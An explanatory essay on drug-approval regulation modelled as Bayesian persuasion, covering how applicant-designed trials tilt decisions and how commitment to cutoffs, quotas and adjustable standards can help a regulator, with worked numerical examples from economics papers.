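# Approval Thresholds and Minimum Evidence Standards When Applicants Design the Tests

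## The regulator's problem when the applicant designs the test

Before a company may sell a new medicine, a public regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve it, based on evidence the company provides. The company, or applicant, chooses the trial's patients, comparison treatment, outcome measure and length, and pays for the work. It earns money only if the regulator approves the medicine, whereas the regulator wants to approve good products and reject bad ones.

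*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) summarises how this arrangement developed in the United States. Early in the twentieth century, a drug company could start selling a medicine whenever it liked. A 1906 law added penalties for adulterated or misbranded medicines. In 1938, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent had killed about 106 people, Congress required companies to submit safety data before marketing. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, Congress gave the FDA much more control over how companies test new drugs. Throughout this period, companies continued to run and pay for the trials.

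Who sponsors a trial seems to affect its results. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials in which different parties tested the same pair of psychiatric drugs against each other. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own maker sponsored the trial. Observable characteristics did not explain the gap, but publication bias, the tendency of unwelcome results to stay unpublished, was an important part of it. Disclosure is the obvious remedy for hidden results. The harder problem is that an applicant can tilt the decision without hiding anything.

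### Prior, posterior and the two errors

Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 drugs that reach final testing work. A regulator that knows only this about the next drug should give it a 0.3 chance of working. This probability is the prior. After the trial, the regulator revises it to get the posterior. If half of all drugs with that trial result work, the posterior is 0.5. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a notice of draft guidance, describes the prior and posterior as a pre-study and a post-study position.

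The regulator can make two mistakes. It can approve a heart drug that does nothing (a false approval) or reject one that would have saved lives (a false rejection). Statisticians describe a test by how often it leads to each mistake.

The significance level limits the risk of a false approval. It is the maximum probability that a product without the claimed property will pass the test. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives the usual value for a test of benefit alone as 2.5%, or 1 in 40. If 40 companies each ran such a trial on a sugar pill, about one would get a positive result.

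A test's power is the probability that it detects a benefit or harm of a stated size when that effect exists. If ten drugs each lower blood pressure by five points, trials with 80% power to detect that fall will on average find eight of them and miss two. A failed trial is therefore weak evidence that a drug does nothing, since the trial may have enrolled too few patients, as the FDA also points out.

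To calculate the probability that a drug which passed is good, the regulator needs the prior probability that a drug is good as well as the trial's significance level and power. If 300 of 1,000 drugs are good, a trial with a 2.5% significance level and 80% power passes 240 good drugs and 17 or 18 bad ones, so the posterior probability that a drug which passed is good is about 0.93. If only 10 of the 1,000 are good, the same trial passes 8 good drugs and about 25 bad ones, and the posterior falls to about 0.24.

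### The applicant's best test

The standard model of the problem comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). In the paper's example, a prosecutor (the sender) chooses what to investigate, and a judge (the receiver) must convict or acquit. The example's numbers apply directly to a drug application.

Suppose the applicant and the regulator both start with a probability of 0.3 that the drug is good. Approving a good drug is worth +1 to the regulator, approving a bad one −1, and rejection 0. The applicant gains the same amount from approval whether the drug is good or bad. The applicant picks a test, and the regulator sees both the test and its result before deciding whether to approve the drug.

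If the posterior is *p*, approval is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1 to the regulator, which is zero or more when *p* is at least 0.5. So 0.5 is the case-by-case cutoff, the lowest posterior at which a regulator that has made no promises in advance is willing to approve. With no test, the posterior stays at 0.3 and the regulator rejects.

Now the applicant. It could run a perfect test, one that passes every good drug and fails every bad one. Approval would then have probability 0.3. The applicant can do better by letting some bad drugs through. Suppose that the test passes every good drug and a share *b* of the bad ones. By Bayes's rule, the posterior after a pass is

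0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*b*).

This is at least 0.5 as long as 0.7*b* is at most 0.3, which means *b* can be at most 3/7, or about 43%. When *b* is exactly 3/7, the test passes 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 of all drugs, and the regulator approves each one that passes.

Failing some of the good drugs would only hurt the applicant. Each good drug that fails is a lost approval, and with fewer good drugs in the group that passes, fewer bad drugs can pass without bringing the posterior below 0.5. A test with more grades of result could not raise the probability of approval above 0.6 either. The posterior, averaged over all the results a test can give, must equal the prior of 0.3. If the regulator approves only when the posterior is at least 0.5, and does so with probability *q*, that average is at least 0.5*q*, so *q* cannot exceed 0.6.

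Half of the approved drugs are bad. On average the regulator gains 0.3 from the good ones and loses 0.3 on the bad ones, so its payoff is the same as if it had rejected every application unread. The table compares this result with the alternatives for 1,000 applications.

| Test | Good drugs approved | Bad drugs approved | Good drugs rejected | Regulator's payoff per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
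| None | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Perfect test | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2.5% significance level, 80% power | 240 | 17.5 | 60 | 0.22 |
| Applicant's best test | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

In the statistical terms above, the applicant's best test has 100% power and a significance level of 43%. Its only errors are false approvals, which earn the applicant money.

The zero in the last row does not depend on symmetrical payoffs. Suppose approving a bad drug gives the regulator a payoff of −3 instead of −1. The case-by-case cutoff rises to 0.75, and the applicant responds with a stricter test that passes only one bad drug in seven. The regulator now approves 300 good drugs and 100 bad ones, and 300 − 3 × 100 is still zero. Fewer bad drugs reach the market when the regulator is more cautious, but the applicant still sets its test at the point where approval is barely worthwhile.

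Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the regulator approves when the posterior is exactly 0.5, where it is indifferent. This assumption looks artificial, but it has little effect on the result. If the test passed 42% of bad drugs instead of 43%, the posterior would be about 0.505, and the regulator would strictly prefer to approve. The applicant would lose less than one percentage point of approval probability, and the regulator's gain would still be close to zero.

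### What the model assumes

A test that passes 43% of worthless drugs may sound like something no company could submit with a straight face. Quite ordinary choices can produce one. Every additional outcome that counts as success gives a useless drug another chance, and the FDA calculates that with ten independent outcomes, each tested at the 2.5% level, the chance of at least one false success is about 22%. By the same arithmetic, 22 outcomes bring it to about 43%. (The FDA asks companies to correct for this, which is already a restriction on the design.)

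The model lets the applicant choose any design, including one tuned to pass exactly three bad drugs in seven. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend part of this by defining a "good" drug as one that the most informative available test would show to be good, so that every other design is a blurred version of a test that exists. Henry and Ottaviani reach the same result without fine tuning, by giving the applicant control only over when to stop. In one version of their model, the applicant runs a plain trial, watches the evidence come in, and decides at each moment whether to continue, give up or apply. Its best plan is to apply as soon as the posterior reaches the regulator's case-by-case cutoff. When testing costs nothing and delay does no harm, an applicant that starts from 0.3 gives up only when the case is hopeless, and it reaches 0.5 with probability 0.3/0.5, which is again 0.6.

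Tests are also free in the baseline model, but real trials are very expensive. This matters for policy because an applicant that pays for its own evidence may abandon a promising drug too early, and a demanding regulator can make this worse. Henry and Ottaviani find that when costs are high enough, society can do better by leaving control with the applicant.

The model also assumes that the regulator sees both the design and the result, so the applicant cannot hide a bad outcome. Kamenica and Gentzkow think drug trials come fairly close to this, since companies must submit designs to the FDA ahead of time and leading medical journals require advance registration. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) relaxes the assumption by letting the sender run one public test, then run more in private and show only the results it likes. The paper cites the painkiller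 Vioxx, whose maker delayed releasing data from post-approval trials that linked it to heart problems. Such secrecy can hurt the sender, because a receiver who suspects hidden results discounts the ones it sees. In the baseline example, though, private follow-up tests would not help the applicant, because a pass already wins approval and a fail already proves the drug bad.

The shared prior is probably the least realistic assumption. A company has usually done years of laboratory work and early trials before the final trial, so it may know that its drug is weak. The baseline model leaves this out by assuming that the applicant does not know whether its drug is good and reports everything it finds.

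### Why seeing the design is not enough

Suppose the regulator reads the protocol and calculates that 43% of bad drugs would pass. It also knows that the applicant chose the test to get as many approvals as possible. If the drug passes, approving and rejecting it are both worth zero on average, or approving is worth slightly more if the applicant has left a small margin. The regulator would have preferred a better test, but that doesn't change what it should do with the result it has. Warning that it would reject drugs backed by weak tests doesn't help either if everyone can see that it will want to approve after a pass. Disclosure doesn't solve this problem because it protects a regulator against deception, and the regulator in this model hasn't been deceived.

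The applicant designs the test knowing how the regulator will respond to whatever result arrives. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (Bergemann, Gan and Li, 2026) shows how much the regulator can lose as a result. It measures a decision rule by its regret, the gap between what the regulator gets and what it could have got had it known the applicant's aims and the tests available to the applicant. If the regulator simply takes the best action after each result, its worst-case regret equals the entire value of full information, which is 0.3 per application in the drug example.

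To recover some of that 0.3, the regulator has to influence the test before the applicant settles on it, or else arrange for more evidence later. It has eight instruments:

- It can fix the approval cutoff in advance, binding itself to a stricter standard than it would apply case by case, though not one so strict that applicants stop testing.
- It can set the significance level, which caps a worthless product's chance of passing and so helps to prevent the danger described in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), a flood of ineffective products from companies for which bluffing pays.
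- It can require minimum power, together with other design rules such as a suitable comparison treatment, so that a trial too small to find a harm does not count as evidence of safety.
- It can decide how many pivotal trials, the ones meant to carry the main weight of proof, an application must contain.
- It can choose how far information from before the trial counts towards the standard of proof.
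- It can agree the protocol with the applicant in writing before the trial begins.
- It can prescribe one standard test for all products of a type, or let each applicant propose a test tailored to its own.
- It can grant conditional approval, which permits sale on limited evidence and obliges the applicant to run further tests afterwards.

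## Fixing the approval cutoff before the test is designed

If the regulator decides case by case, the applicant in the baseline example designs its test so that a favorable result produces a posterior of 0.5. Suppose instead that, before the applicant designs the test, the regulator publicly binds itself to approve only drugs with a posterior of at least 0.8, which economists call commitment. The applicant still designs the test to get as many approvals as possible, but a favorable result now has to produce a posterior of 0.8.

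To see what the regulator gains, let *p* now be the prior, *q* the announced cutoff, *b* the regulator's gain from approving a good drug and *c* its loss from approving a bad one. The applicant's best test again passes every good drug and as many bad ones as the cutoff allows, so the drugs that pass have a posterior of exactly *q*. All the good drugs are among them, which means that the share of drugs that pass is *p*/*q*. Each approval is worth *qb* − (1 − *q*)*c* on average, and the regulator's payoff per application is

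(*p*/*q*) × [*qb* − (1 − *q*)*c*] = *p*(*b* + *c*) − *pc*/*q*.

Only the last term depends on the cutoff, and it shrinks as *q* rises, so a higher cutoff increases the regulator's payoff. At the case-by-case cutoff, *c*/(*b* + *c*), the two terms cancel and the regulator gets nothing. A regulator that gains 1 from each good drug and loses 3 from each bad one breaks even at 0.75. If it commits to a cutoff of 0.9, it gets 0.20 per application.

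The table gives the results for 1,000 applications in the baseline example, with a prior of 0.3, a gain of 1 and a loss of 1.

| Announced cutoff | Good drugs approved | Bad drugs approved | Regulator's payoff per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 200 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 75 | 0.225 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 33 | 0.267 |
| 1 | 300 | 0 | 0.30 |

The regulator approves all 300 good drugs in every row, because the applicant can always screen out more bad drugs without losing any good ones. So if tests are free and the applicant can run any test it likes, the regulator should demand proof. Henry and Ottaviani get the same answer in their model, where a regulator that commits to a standard learns the truth and makes neither kind of error if research is free and there is no cost of delay.

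The applicant in this example does not know whether its drug is good, but *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) studies applicants that know their own quality. They put effort into raising a noisy score, as students do when they cram for an entrance exam, and better applicants find this easier. If the institution judges each score case by case, a more precise exam can leave it worse off. Once the exam is fairly precise, further precision makes cramming less risky and draws in more weak applicants. If the institution commits to a high standard in advance, extra precision draws in only good applicants, so it always helps the institution. The case for commitment therefore holds even when applicants know their own quality.

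### When the applicant cannot supply proof

No real trial can prove that a drug is good. With a prior of 0.3, a posterior of 0.8 requires a result about 9.3 times as likely from a good drug as from a bad one. A posterior of 1 requires a result that a bad drug could never produce, but in a trial with a limited number of patients, a bad drug can always do well by chance. Even passing a trial with a 2.5% significance level and 80% power only raises the posterior to 0.93. A regulator that had committed to a cutoff of 0.95 would reject every drug that passed such a trial, including 240 good drugs for every 1,000 tested.

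Gan and Li (2026), in *Screening for Choice Sets*, work through a simple case of limited tests. Each test is equally accurate on good and bad drugs, so a test with accuracy 0.9 passes 90% of the good drugs and fails 90% of the bad ones. For accuracy *a* and a prior of 0.3, the posterior after a pass is

0.3*a* / [0.3*a* + 0.7(1 − *a*)].

The share of drugs that pass is 0.7 − 0.4*a*. If the regulator approves all of them, its payoff per application is 0.3*a* − 0.7(1 − *a*), which simplifies to *a* − 0.7.

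| Accuracy | Share of drugs that pass | Posterior after a pass | Regulator's payoff per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 42% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 38% | 0.632 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 34% | 0.794 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 30% | 1 | 0.30 |

Most drugs are bad, so a more accurate test fails more drugs. The regulator wants an accurate test, which the applicant wants to avoid. If the regulator decides case by case, an applicant that could run a test with accuracy 0.9 will choose one with accuracy 0.7 instead.

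Suppose that some companies can reach an accuracy of 0.9 and others only 0.8, perhaps because they study a rare disease and cannot find enough patients, and that the regulator cannot tell them apart. If it commits to a cutoff of 0.79, a company that can reach 0.9 has to use almost all of its accuracy, and the regulator gains about 0.20 per application. A company that can reach only 0.8 never gets a drug approved, so the regulator gains nothing from it.

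If the regulator commits to a cutoff of 0.63 instead, companies limited to 0.8 accuracy can just meet it, and the regulator gains about 0.10 from each of their applications. But it gains only 0.10 from the other companies' applications too, because those companies now cut their accuracy to 0.8 and get 38% of their drugs approved instead of 34%. A cutoff between 0.63 and 0.79 is worse for the regulator than 0.79, since it still shuts out the companies limited to 0.8 and lets the others use less accurate tests.

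The better choice depends on how common each kind of company is. If a share *s* of applications comes from companies that can reach 0.9, the high cutoff yields 0.20*s* and the low one yields 0.10, so the regulator should choose the high cutoff only if *s* is more than one half. This required share depends heavily on what the weaker companies can reach. If they could reach 0.85, the low cutoff (which would then be about 0.71) would yield 0.15, and the high cutoff would be better only if *s* were more than three quarters.

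With a separate cutoff for each kind of company, the regulator would earn 0.15 on average from an even mix, instead of 0.10. But it can't set those cutoffs by asking companies what they can do, because a company that can reach 0.9 would say 0.8 to get the lower cutoff and more approvals.

### Punishing a poor test or fixing the approval rate

The regulator sees the design of the test as well as its result, so it can base its decision on both. Bergemann and colleagues start with a regulator that knows exactly which tests the applicant can run. The regulator names the best of these tests and promises to reject the drug if the applicant runs any other, whatever the result, a rule economists call "shoot-the-agent". A company that can reach 0.9 runs the named test, because a 34% chance of approval is better than none, and the regulator gets the full 0.20. Once the company has run that test, the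 regulator can approve whenever approval looks worthwhile.

To use this rule, the regulator must know how to penalize an applicant and when to do it. A drug regulator knows how, since rejection is the worst thing it can do to an applicant, but knowing when is much harder. If the regulator requires a test with accuracy 0.9 and the company can reach only 0.8, the regulator rejects all of that company's drugs and gives up the 0.10 per application that it could have had.

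Bergemann and colleagues recommend a quota rule instead. The regulator fixes the probability of approval in advance and keeps to it whatever test the applicant runs. In their example, a chief executive orders every division to dismiss 10% of its staff and lets each manager's ratings decide who goes. A drug regulator with a quota of 30% would approve the 30% of applications with the best results. If 40% of drugs passed their tests, the regulator would reject some of them, and if only 20% passed, it would approve some that had failed.

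Under the quota, a company has the same chance of approval whether its test is sloppy or accurate, so its desire for approval doesn't affect which test it chooses. If it also cares even slightly about whether the regulator approves the right drugs, it runs the most informative test it can.

The drawback of fixing the cutoff in advance is that the regulator sometimes makes decisions it knows to be wrong. To account for this, Bergemann and colleagues split regret, the regulator's shortfall from what it could have achieved, into two parts. Decision loss is what the regulator would lose by sticking to its rule even if the applicant ran the best available test. Agency loss is the further loss caused by the applicant running a different test.

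When a drug company could run a perfect test, a regulator that decides case by case has no decision loss, because it would use the test perfectly. But it has an agency loss of 0.30, because the company doesn't run that test. Under a quota of 22.5%, a company that cares a little about the right outcome runs the perfect test. The regulator then approves 225 of the 300 good drugs and no bad ones, so its agency loss is zero and its decision loss is 0.075.

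The best quota equalizes the worst-case losses from setting it too high and too low. In the drug example, that quota is about 22.5%. If no informative test exists, the regulator blindly approves 225 of every 1,000 drugs and loses about 0.09 per application. If the best available test passes 37% of drugs with a posterior of 0.82, the regulator rejects many drugs it should approve and again falls short by about 0.09.

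Bergemann and colleagues prove that the regulator should eliminate agency loss rather than accept some of each loss. If a rule led to more approvals after one test than after another, an applicant with a strong enough preference would choose its test by the approval rate and not by how much the test reveals. The regulator does not know what the applicant prefers, so it cannot rule out that the applicant will pick the least informative test.

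This result requires the applicant to partly share the regulator's aims. Formally, the applicant's payoff is the regulator's payoff plus a bonus that depends only on the decision. The bonus can be enormous, but the applicant must still care somewhat whether the drug works. A company might care because it fears lawsuits or a later withdrawal of the drug from the market.

A company that cares only about approval is indifferent between all tests under a quota. If it chooses the test that is best for the regulator, the result still holds. If it chooses the worst one, the best quota is the one suited to the least informative test. When the regulator cannot count on any evidence and the prior is 0.3, that quota is zero, so the regulator should reject everything and does no better than it would by deciding case by case. The same is true if the applicant's preferences can depend in any way on whether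 the drug is good. This is a serious weakness for drug approval, because accurate trials usually need more patients, and even a small saving would lead an indifferent company to choose a worse test.

### A quota with a minimum standard

The quota model also assumes, unnecessarily, that the regulator does not know whether the applicant wants approval. A drug regulator can be quite sure that an applicant does. Gan and Li instead assume that the regulator knows the applicant's aim and how common each level of ability is, but not a particular applicant's ability.

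An applicant that can run accurate tests can always hide that ability. To get it to use those tests, the regulator must give it at least as good a chance of approval as less able applicants get. If the regulator decided case by case and every applicant ran its best test, the approval rate would fall from 42% to 30% as accuracy rose from 0.7 to 1. The regulator does best by offering the same chance of approval to every applicant that can produce good enough evidence.

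In practice, the regulator ranks results by their posterior and approves from the top down until it has filled its quota, but never approves a drug with a posterior below 0.5. This minimum keeps it from filling the quota with drugs that are probably bad. The next table shows the regulator's payoff per application under each rule, depending on how accurate a test the company can run. It assumes that companies choose the better test when they are indifferent.

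| Rule | Company can reach 0.9 | Company can reach 0.8 | Company can reach 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case by case | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cutoff of 0.79 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Cutoff of 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Quota of 34%, no minimum | 0.20 | 0.09 | −0.04 |
| Quota of 34%, minimum of 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0 |

If half of the applications come from companies that can reach 0.9 and half from companies that can reach 0.8, the regulator earns about 0.145 on average with a quota and a minimum standard. It would earn 0.10 with the best single cutoff and 0.15 if it could see each company's ability. The quota with a minimum standard therefore recovers nearly all of the 0.05 that the regulator loses under a single cutoff because it can't see ability.

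But Gan and Li also assume that an indifferent applicant does what the regulator would like. A company that preferred less accurate tests could run one with accuracy 0.7 and still get its 34%, while the regulator would gain nothing. Raising the minimum standard from 0.5 to 0.63 would limit this loss, because every approval would then benefit the regulator, and it would get at least 0.09 from any company able to meet the standard. So a regulator that doubts its applicants' goodwill still needs a strict cutoff, even if it has a quota.

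A quota would also be awkward to defend in public. If 38% of a company's drugs pass and the quota is 34%, the regulator has to reject about one in ten of the passing drugs at random and tell patients that those drugs had met the standard.

### The temptation to relent

All these rules assume that the regulator will stick to the rule it announced. Suppose it has announced a cutoff of 0.8 and a drug arrives with a 0.7 posterior probability of working. Approval is worth 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4 to the regulator and rejection is worth nothing, so it now wants to approve.

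In the baseline model, this situation never arises if applicants believe the announcement, because they design tests that lead either to 0.8 or to certainty that the drug is bad. Real trials can end anywhere in between. The cutoff is even harder to keep when some applicants cannot run more accurate tests. If a company is limited to accuracy 0.8, every drug that passes its test has a posterior of 0.63, so under a cutoff of 0.79 the regulator has to keep rejecting drugs that probably work.

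If applicants expect the regulator to relent, they go back to designing tests for a posterior of 0.5, and the gain from commitment disappears. But the regulator does not have to be perfectly firm. A company that respects the cutoff of 0.8 gets approval with probability 0.375. If it aims for 0.5 instead, it reaches that posterior with probability 0.6, but is then approved only if the regulator relents. Aiming for 0.5 is therefore better for the company only if the regulator relents more than 62.5% of the time. For a cutoff of 1 the figure is 50%, so the regulator must hold firm more often to sustain a stricter cutoff.

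A regulator that handles many applications has a reason to keep to its cutoff. Approving the drug at 0.7 gains it 0.4 once. If later applicants see this and start to aim for 0.5, the regulator loses 0.225 on each of their applications, so two of them outweigh the gain. A regulator known to be lenient can also regain credibility by rejecting applications. It loses almost nothing by doing so, because applicants that expect leniency submit drugs with a posterior barely above 0.5.

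This argument is weaker than it looks, because it depends on later applicants noticing that the regulator has lowered its standard. A posterior depends on judgement, so outsiders may be unable to tell a lowered standard from an honest reading of unusual evidence. The argument also depends on officials caring about future applications, but those who are about to leave the agency, or under pressure from patients with no other treatment, may care more about the current one. For a rare type of product, there may be no later applicants to influence.

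In *Information Bargaining*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) separate two advantages that the standard model gives the sender, which are controlling the information and making the first proposal. They attribute most of the sender's leverage to the first proposal. A regulator can take over that advantage by announcing its cutoff before the applicant designs a test, but the applicant keeps it if it presents a finished trial before the announcement. Lin and colleagues also warn that repeated dealings do not automatically give anyone the power to go first. The players need an explicit way to bind themselves, such as legislation or perhaps a written agreement on the trial protocol.

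Competition between applicants can also help because, as Si and Zhou point out, it gives an institution some commitment power. A university with a fixed number of places has to turn away decent candidates when better ones apply, even if it would like to admit them. A drug regulator has no fixed number of places, so it would have to create scarcity itself, for example with a quota.

At 0.7, the regulator may also be able to wait for more data instead of approving or rejecting for good. If it can, and testing is free, a drug at 0.7 will reach 0.8 with probability 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%. Each approval at 0.8 is worth 0.6, so waiting is worth 0.525, more than the 0.4 from approving now. Henry and Ottaviani find that a regulator that can ask for more research requires a higher cutoff than the case-by-case one, even without any commitment. They compare this to the FDA's position after 1938, when it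 gained the power to demand further evidence. They see the FDA since 1962 as committing to a standard before research starts, for example by defining the margin of error. But waiting fails if the company would drop the drug rather than pay for another trial. The regulator must then either approve at 0.7 or lose a drug that probably works.

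## Keeping the standard low enough that applicants still test

In the baseline example, tests are free, so the applicant runs one however strict the regulator is. Suppose instead that approval is worth 10 to the applicant and that a test costs 4, whatever its design. If the regulator announces a cutoff of *q*, the applicant's best test wins approval with probability 0.3/*q*. The applicant therefore tests only if

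10 × 0.3/*q* ≥ 4,

which means that *q* can be at most 0.75. At that cutoff, the applicant wins approval 40% of the time and just covers its costs. The regulator's payoff is 0.6 − 0.3/0.75 = 0.20 per application. At any higher cutoff the applicant saves its money, and the regulator rejects the untested drug and gets nothing.

The regulator loses far more by overshooting this limit than by undershooting it. With a cutoff of 0.74 it would get about 0.195, a loss of only 0.005, but with a cutoff of 0.76 it would lose the whole 0.20. A regulator that is unsure what tests cost should therefore err towards a lower cutoff.

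If approval is worth *V* and a test costs *K*, the highest cutoff at which the applicant still tests is 0.3*V*/*K*, capped at 1. Cheaper tests and larger markets both allow a stricter standard.

| Value of approval | Cost of a test | Highest workable cutoff | Regulator's payoff per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.30 |
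| 8 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.267 |

Some drugs have no workable cutoff. If a disease is so rare that approval is worth only 5, and the test still costs 4, the applicant tests only if the cutoff is 0.375 or lower. The regulator loses on average from approving at that level, so it would need to make the test cheaper or find someone else to pay for it. A lower prior also reduces the highest cutoff at which the applicant will test. When approval is worth 10 and the test costs 4, that limit is 0.5 for a drug with a prior of 0.2 instead of 0.3, so a uniform cutoff of 0.75 would end research on drugs with the lower prior.

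### Giving up halfway

Companies usually pay for research as it proceeds and can stop when the results disappoint. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the applicant gives up when a little more research would no longer raise the chance of approval enough to cover its cost. A higher cutoff makes the applicant give up at a higher posterior, because an applicant further from the cutoff is quicker to abandon a drug after bad news.

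The next table applies the model to 1,000 drugs with a prior of 0.3, assuming that delay does no harm and that research costs lead an applicant facing a cutoff of 0.5 to give up when the posterior falls to 0.10. If an applicant faces a cutoff of *q* and gives up at *s*, its chance of approval is (0.3 − *s*)/(*q* − *s*), since the average posterior must equal the prior.

| Cutoff | Applicant gives up at | Good drugs approved | Bad drugs approved | Good drugs abandoned or never tested | Regulator's payoff per application |
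|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 250 | 250 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 217 | 145 | 83 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 175 | 75 | 125 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 115 | 29 | 185 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | Does not start | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 |

When tests were free, the regulator approved all 300 good drugs at every cutoff. Now that tests cost money, the regulator approves fewer good drugs each time it raises the cutoff. Above about 0.72, this loss outweighs the gain from keeping out bad drugs.

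### Who should control the decision

Henry and Ottaviani use this model to compare three ways of dividing power. Under applicant control, the applicant may apply only once and the regulator must approve or reject immediately, so the applicant stops testing at the case-by-case cutoff. A regulator with more power can require more research, but cannot commit to a cutoff in advance. A regulator with commitment fixes its cutoff before research begins.

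A regulator that can always ask for more evidence sets the highest cutoff of the three, because it does not pay for the research. In the example above, where delay is harmless, it would demand near certainty, and an applicant that foresaw this would never start testing. A regulator that can commit does better by promising to approve at a lower cutoff. The applicant then continues longer after bad results, and both sides gain. Commitment therefore makes the regulator stricter than it would be if it decided case by case, but more lenient than if it could keep asking for more.

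Applicant control leads to the most false approvals and the fewest false rejections. Even so, Henry and Ottaviani find that it is best for society when research is expensive enough. A company stops research too early no matter who controls the decision, because it ignores what patients would gain if further research showed the drug to be good. Applicant control reduces this problem because the lower cutoff keeps the company testing for longer. High research costs also make it sensible to accept weaker evidence, but a regulator that doesn't pay for the research has no reason to do so. Applicant control is also best if delay does enough harm, or if approval is valuable enough to the company.

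This conclusion depends on what counts as good for society. Henry and Ottaviani add the company's profit to the patients' benefit and subtract the cost of research. Patients gain nothing from the research under applicant control, as in the baseline example, so a regulator whose duty is only to patients would never choose applicant control. The result is also purely theoretical and does not show whether real trials are expensive enough for it to apply.

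A regulator that does count research costs may sometimes want to discourage testing. If a drug's price is high, a company may run trials that are worth more to it than to anyone else, and the regulator can stop this with a stricter cutoff. Trials also compete for patients. Henry and Ottaviani cite a 2017 newspaper report that about 1,000 immunotherapy trials were under way at once, making it hard to recruit enough people. For very unpromising drugs, the regulator may do best to prevent research. The FDA can put human trials on hold before they start, and in 2013 it did so for 8.9% of 1,410 applications, though it later allowed about half of those to proceed.

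### Lowering the cutoff when the applicant is about to quit

A regulator that keeps the cutoff fixed misses a chance to learn more about the drug. With the cutoff of 0.7 in the table above, the applicant is about to quit when the posterior falls to 0.17. If the regulator lowers the cutoff to 0.6 at that moment, the applicant continues testing until the posterior falls to 0.13.

Of the 1,000 drugs, 749 fall to 0.17, and about 58 of these recover to 0.6. About 35 of the 58 are good and 23 are bad, so the regulator's payoff rises from 0.100 to about 0.112. The regulator loses nothing on the 251 drugs that reached 0.7 first, because it held those to the original standard.

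The best version of this rule comes from McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*. Evidence arrives gradually, both sides see it, and the applicant can quit at any time. The regulator announces at the start how its cutoff will respond to the results:

- The cutoff stays fixed as long as the applicant is willing to continue.
- If the evidence becomes so poor that the applicant would quit, the regulator lowers the cutoff by just enough to keep it testing.
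- If the evidence then improves, the cutoff stays at its new level. It never rises again, and it falls further only when the evidence reaches a new low.
- Once the evidence reaches a fixed lower limit, further concessions would cost the regulator more than they are worth, and it lets the applicant go.

The regulator therefore needs to track only the current evidence and the worst point the evidence has reached. It could keep the applicant testing in other ways, such as one large cut to the standard that it later reverses, but McClellan proves that no other rule does better.

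The regulator might raise the cutoff again once the results improve and the applicant has spent its money. McClellan shows that a regulator that cannot bind itself can still achieve the same outcome as one that can, provided that the applicant has no private information.

A regulator can lower its cutoff without announcing a new one. Suppose a drug fails one trial and the regulator allows a second with the same pass mark. If the drug passes, the two trials together are weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt would have been, so the regulator has lowered its cutoff by leaving the pass mark unchanged. This is sensible only if the regulator sees the failed trial and takes it into account.

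McClellan also points to Alzheimer's disease, where repeated failures had discouraged companies from investing. In 2018 the FDA proposed dropping one of the criteria for a successful trial. The motive was similar, although that case involved many drugs from different companies and the basic model has only one.

### The fast track

If companies know more about their drugs than the regulator does, the regulator would like to set a lower cutoff for the most promising drugs, but then every company would claim its drug was promising.

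McClellan's solution is a fast track with a penalty for failure. A company that reports good prospects gets a low initial approval cutoff. If the evidence falls to a set failure line, the company loses its place on the fast track and the cutoff jumps up. The company can keep testing, and the cutoff gradually comes down if the evidence gets worse. A company that has exaggerated its prospects knows its evidence is more likely to fall to the failure line, so the fast track is worth less to it than to an honest applicant.

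Similarly, the FDA can remove a drug from its Fast Track programme if results no longer suggest that the drug will meet an unmet medical need. According to McClellan, the regulator can offer easier terms at the start because it can threaten removal later.

Private information also changes the effect of testing costs. If the applicant knows no more than the regulator, higher costs always hurt the regulator because they make the applicant quit sooner. If the applicant knows more, McClellan finds that higher costs can help the regulator by deterring companies that know their product is poor. Chen, Hossain and Chen study how to set the pass mark of a statistical test for such applicants in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*.

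### More false approvals after long testing

Under a fixed cutoff of 0.7, 30% of approved drugs are bad, however long the testing took. When the regulator lowers the cutoff to 0.6 for applicants that are about to quit, 40% of those approved at that cutoff are bad. McClellan's model therefore predicts more false approvals among drugs that took a long time to win approval. If a regulator found this pattern in its records, the extra errors could have come from lowering the cutoff to get evidence it would otherwise never have received, rather than from reviewers becoming careless.

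*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) offers some evidence on how errors vary with the length of testing. In its model, the company knows more about its drug than the regulator does, and larger companies can test more cheaply. After a short period of testing, the regulator is suspicious of companies with high testing costs, since they have a reason to skip further tests. It trusts large companies more, so more of their bad drugs get through. After long testing, the regulator reasons that a company with high costs would not have continued unless it believed in its drug, so more bad drugs from smaller companies get through.

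Nobody can observe a false approval directly, so Carpenter and Ting used two indirect measures. For 196 drugs that the FDA approved between 1976 and 1985, they counted the lines of serious label changes listed in a government report. For 1,071 drugs approved over about 25 years, they recorded whether the drug later left the market in at least one other highly developed country, as 6.1% did. They measured a company's size by how many experimental drugs it had previously developed.

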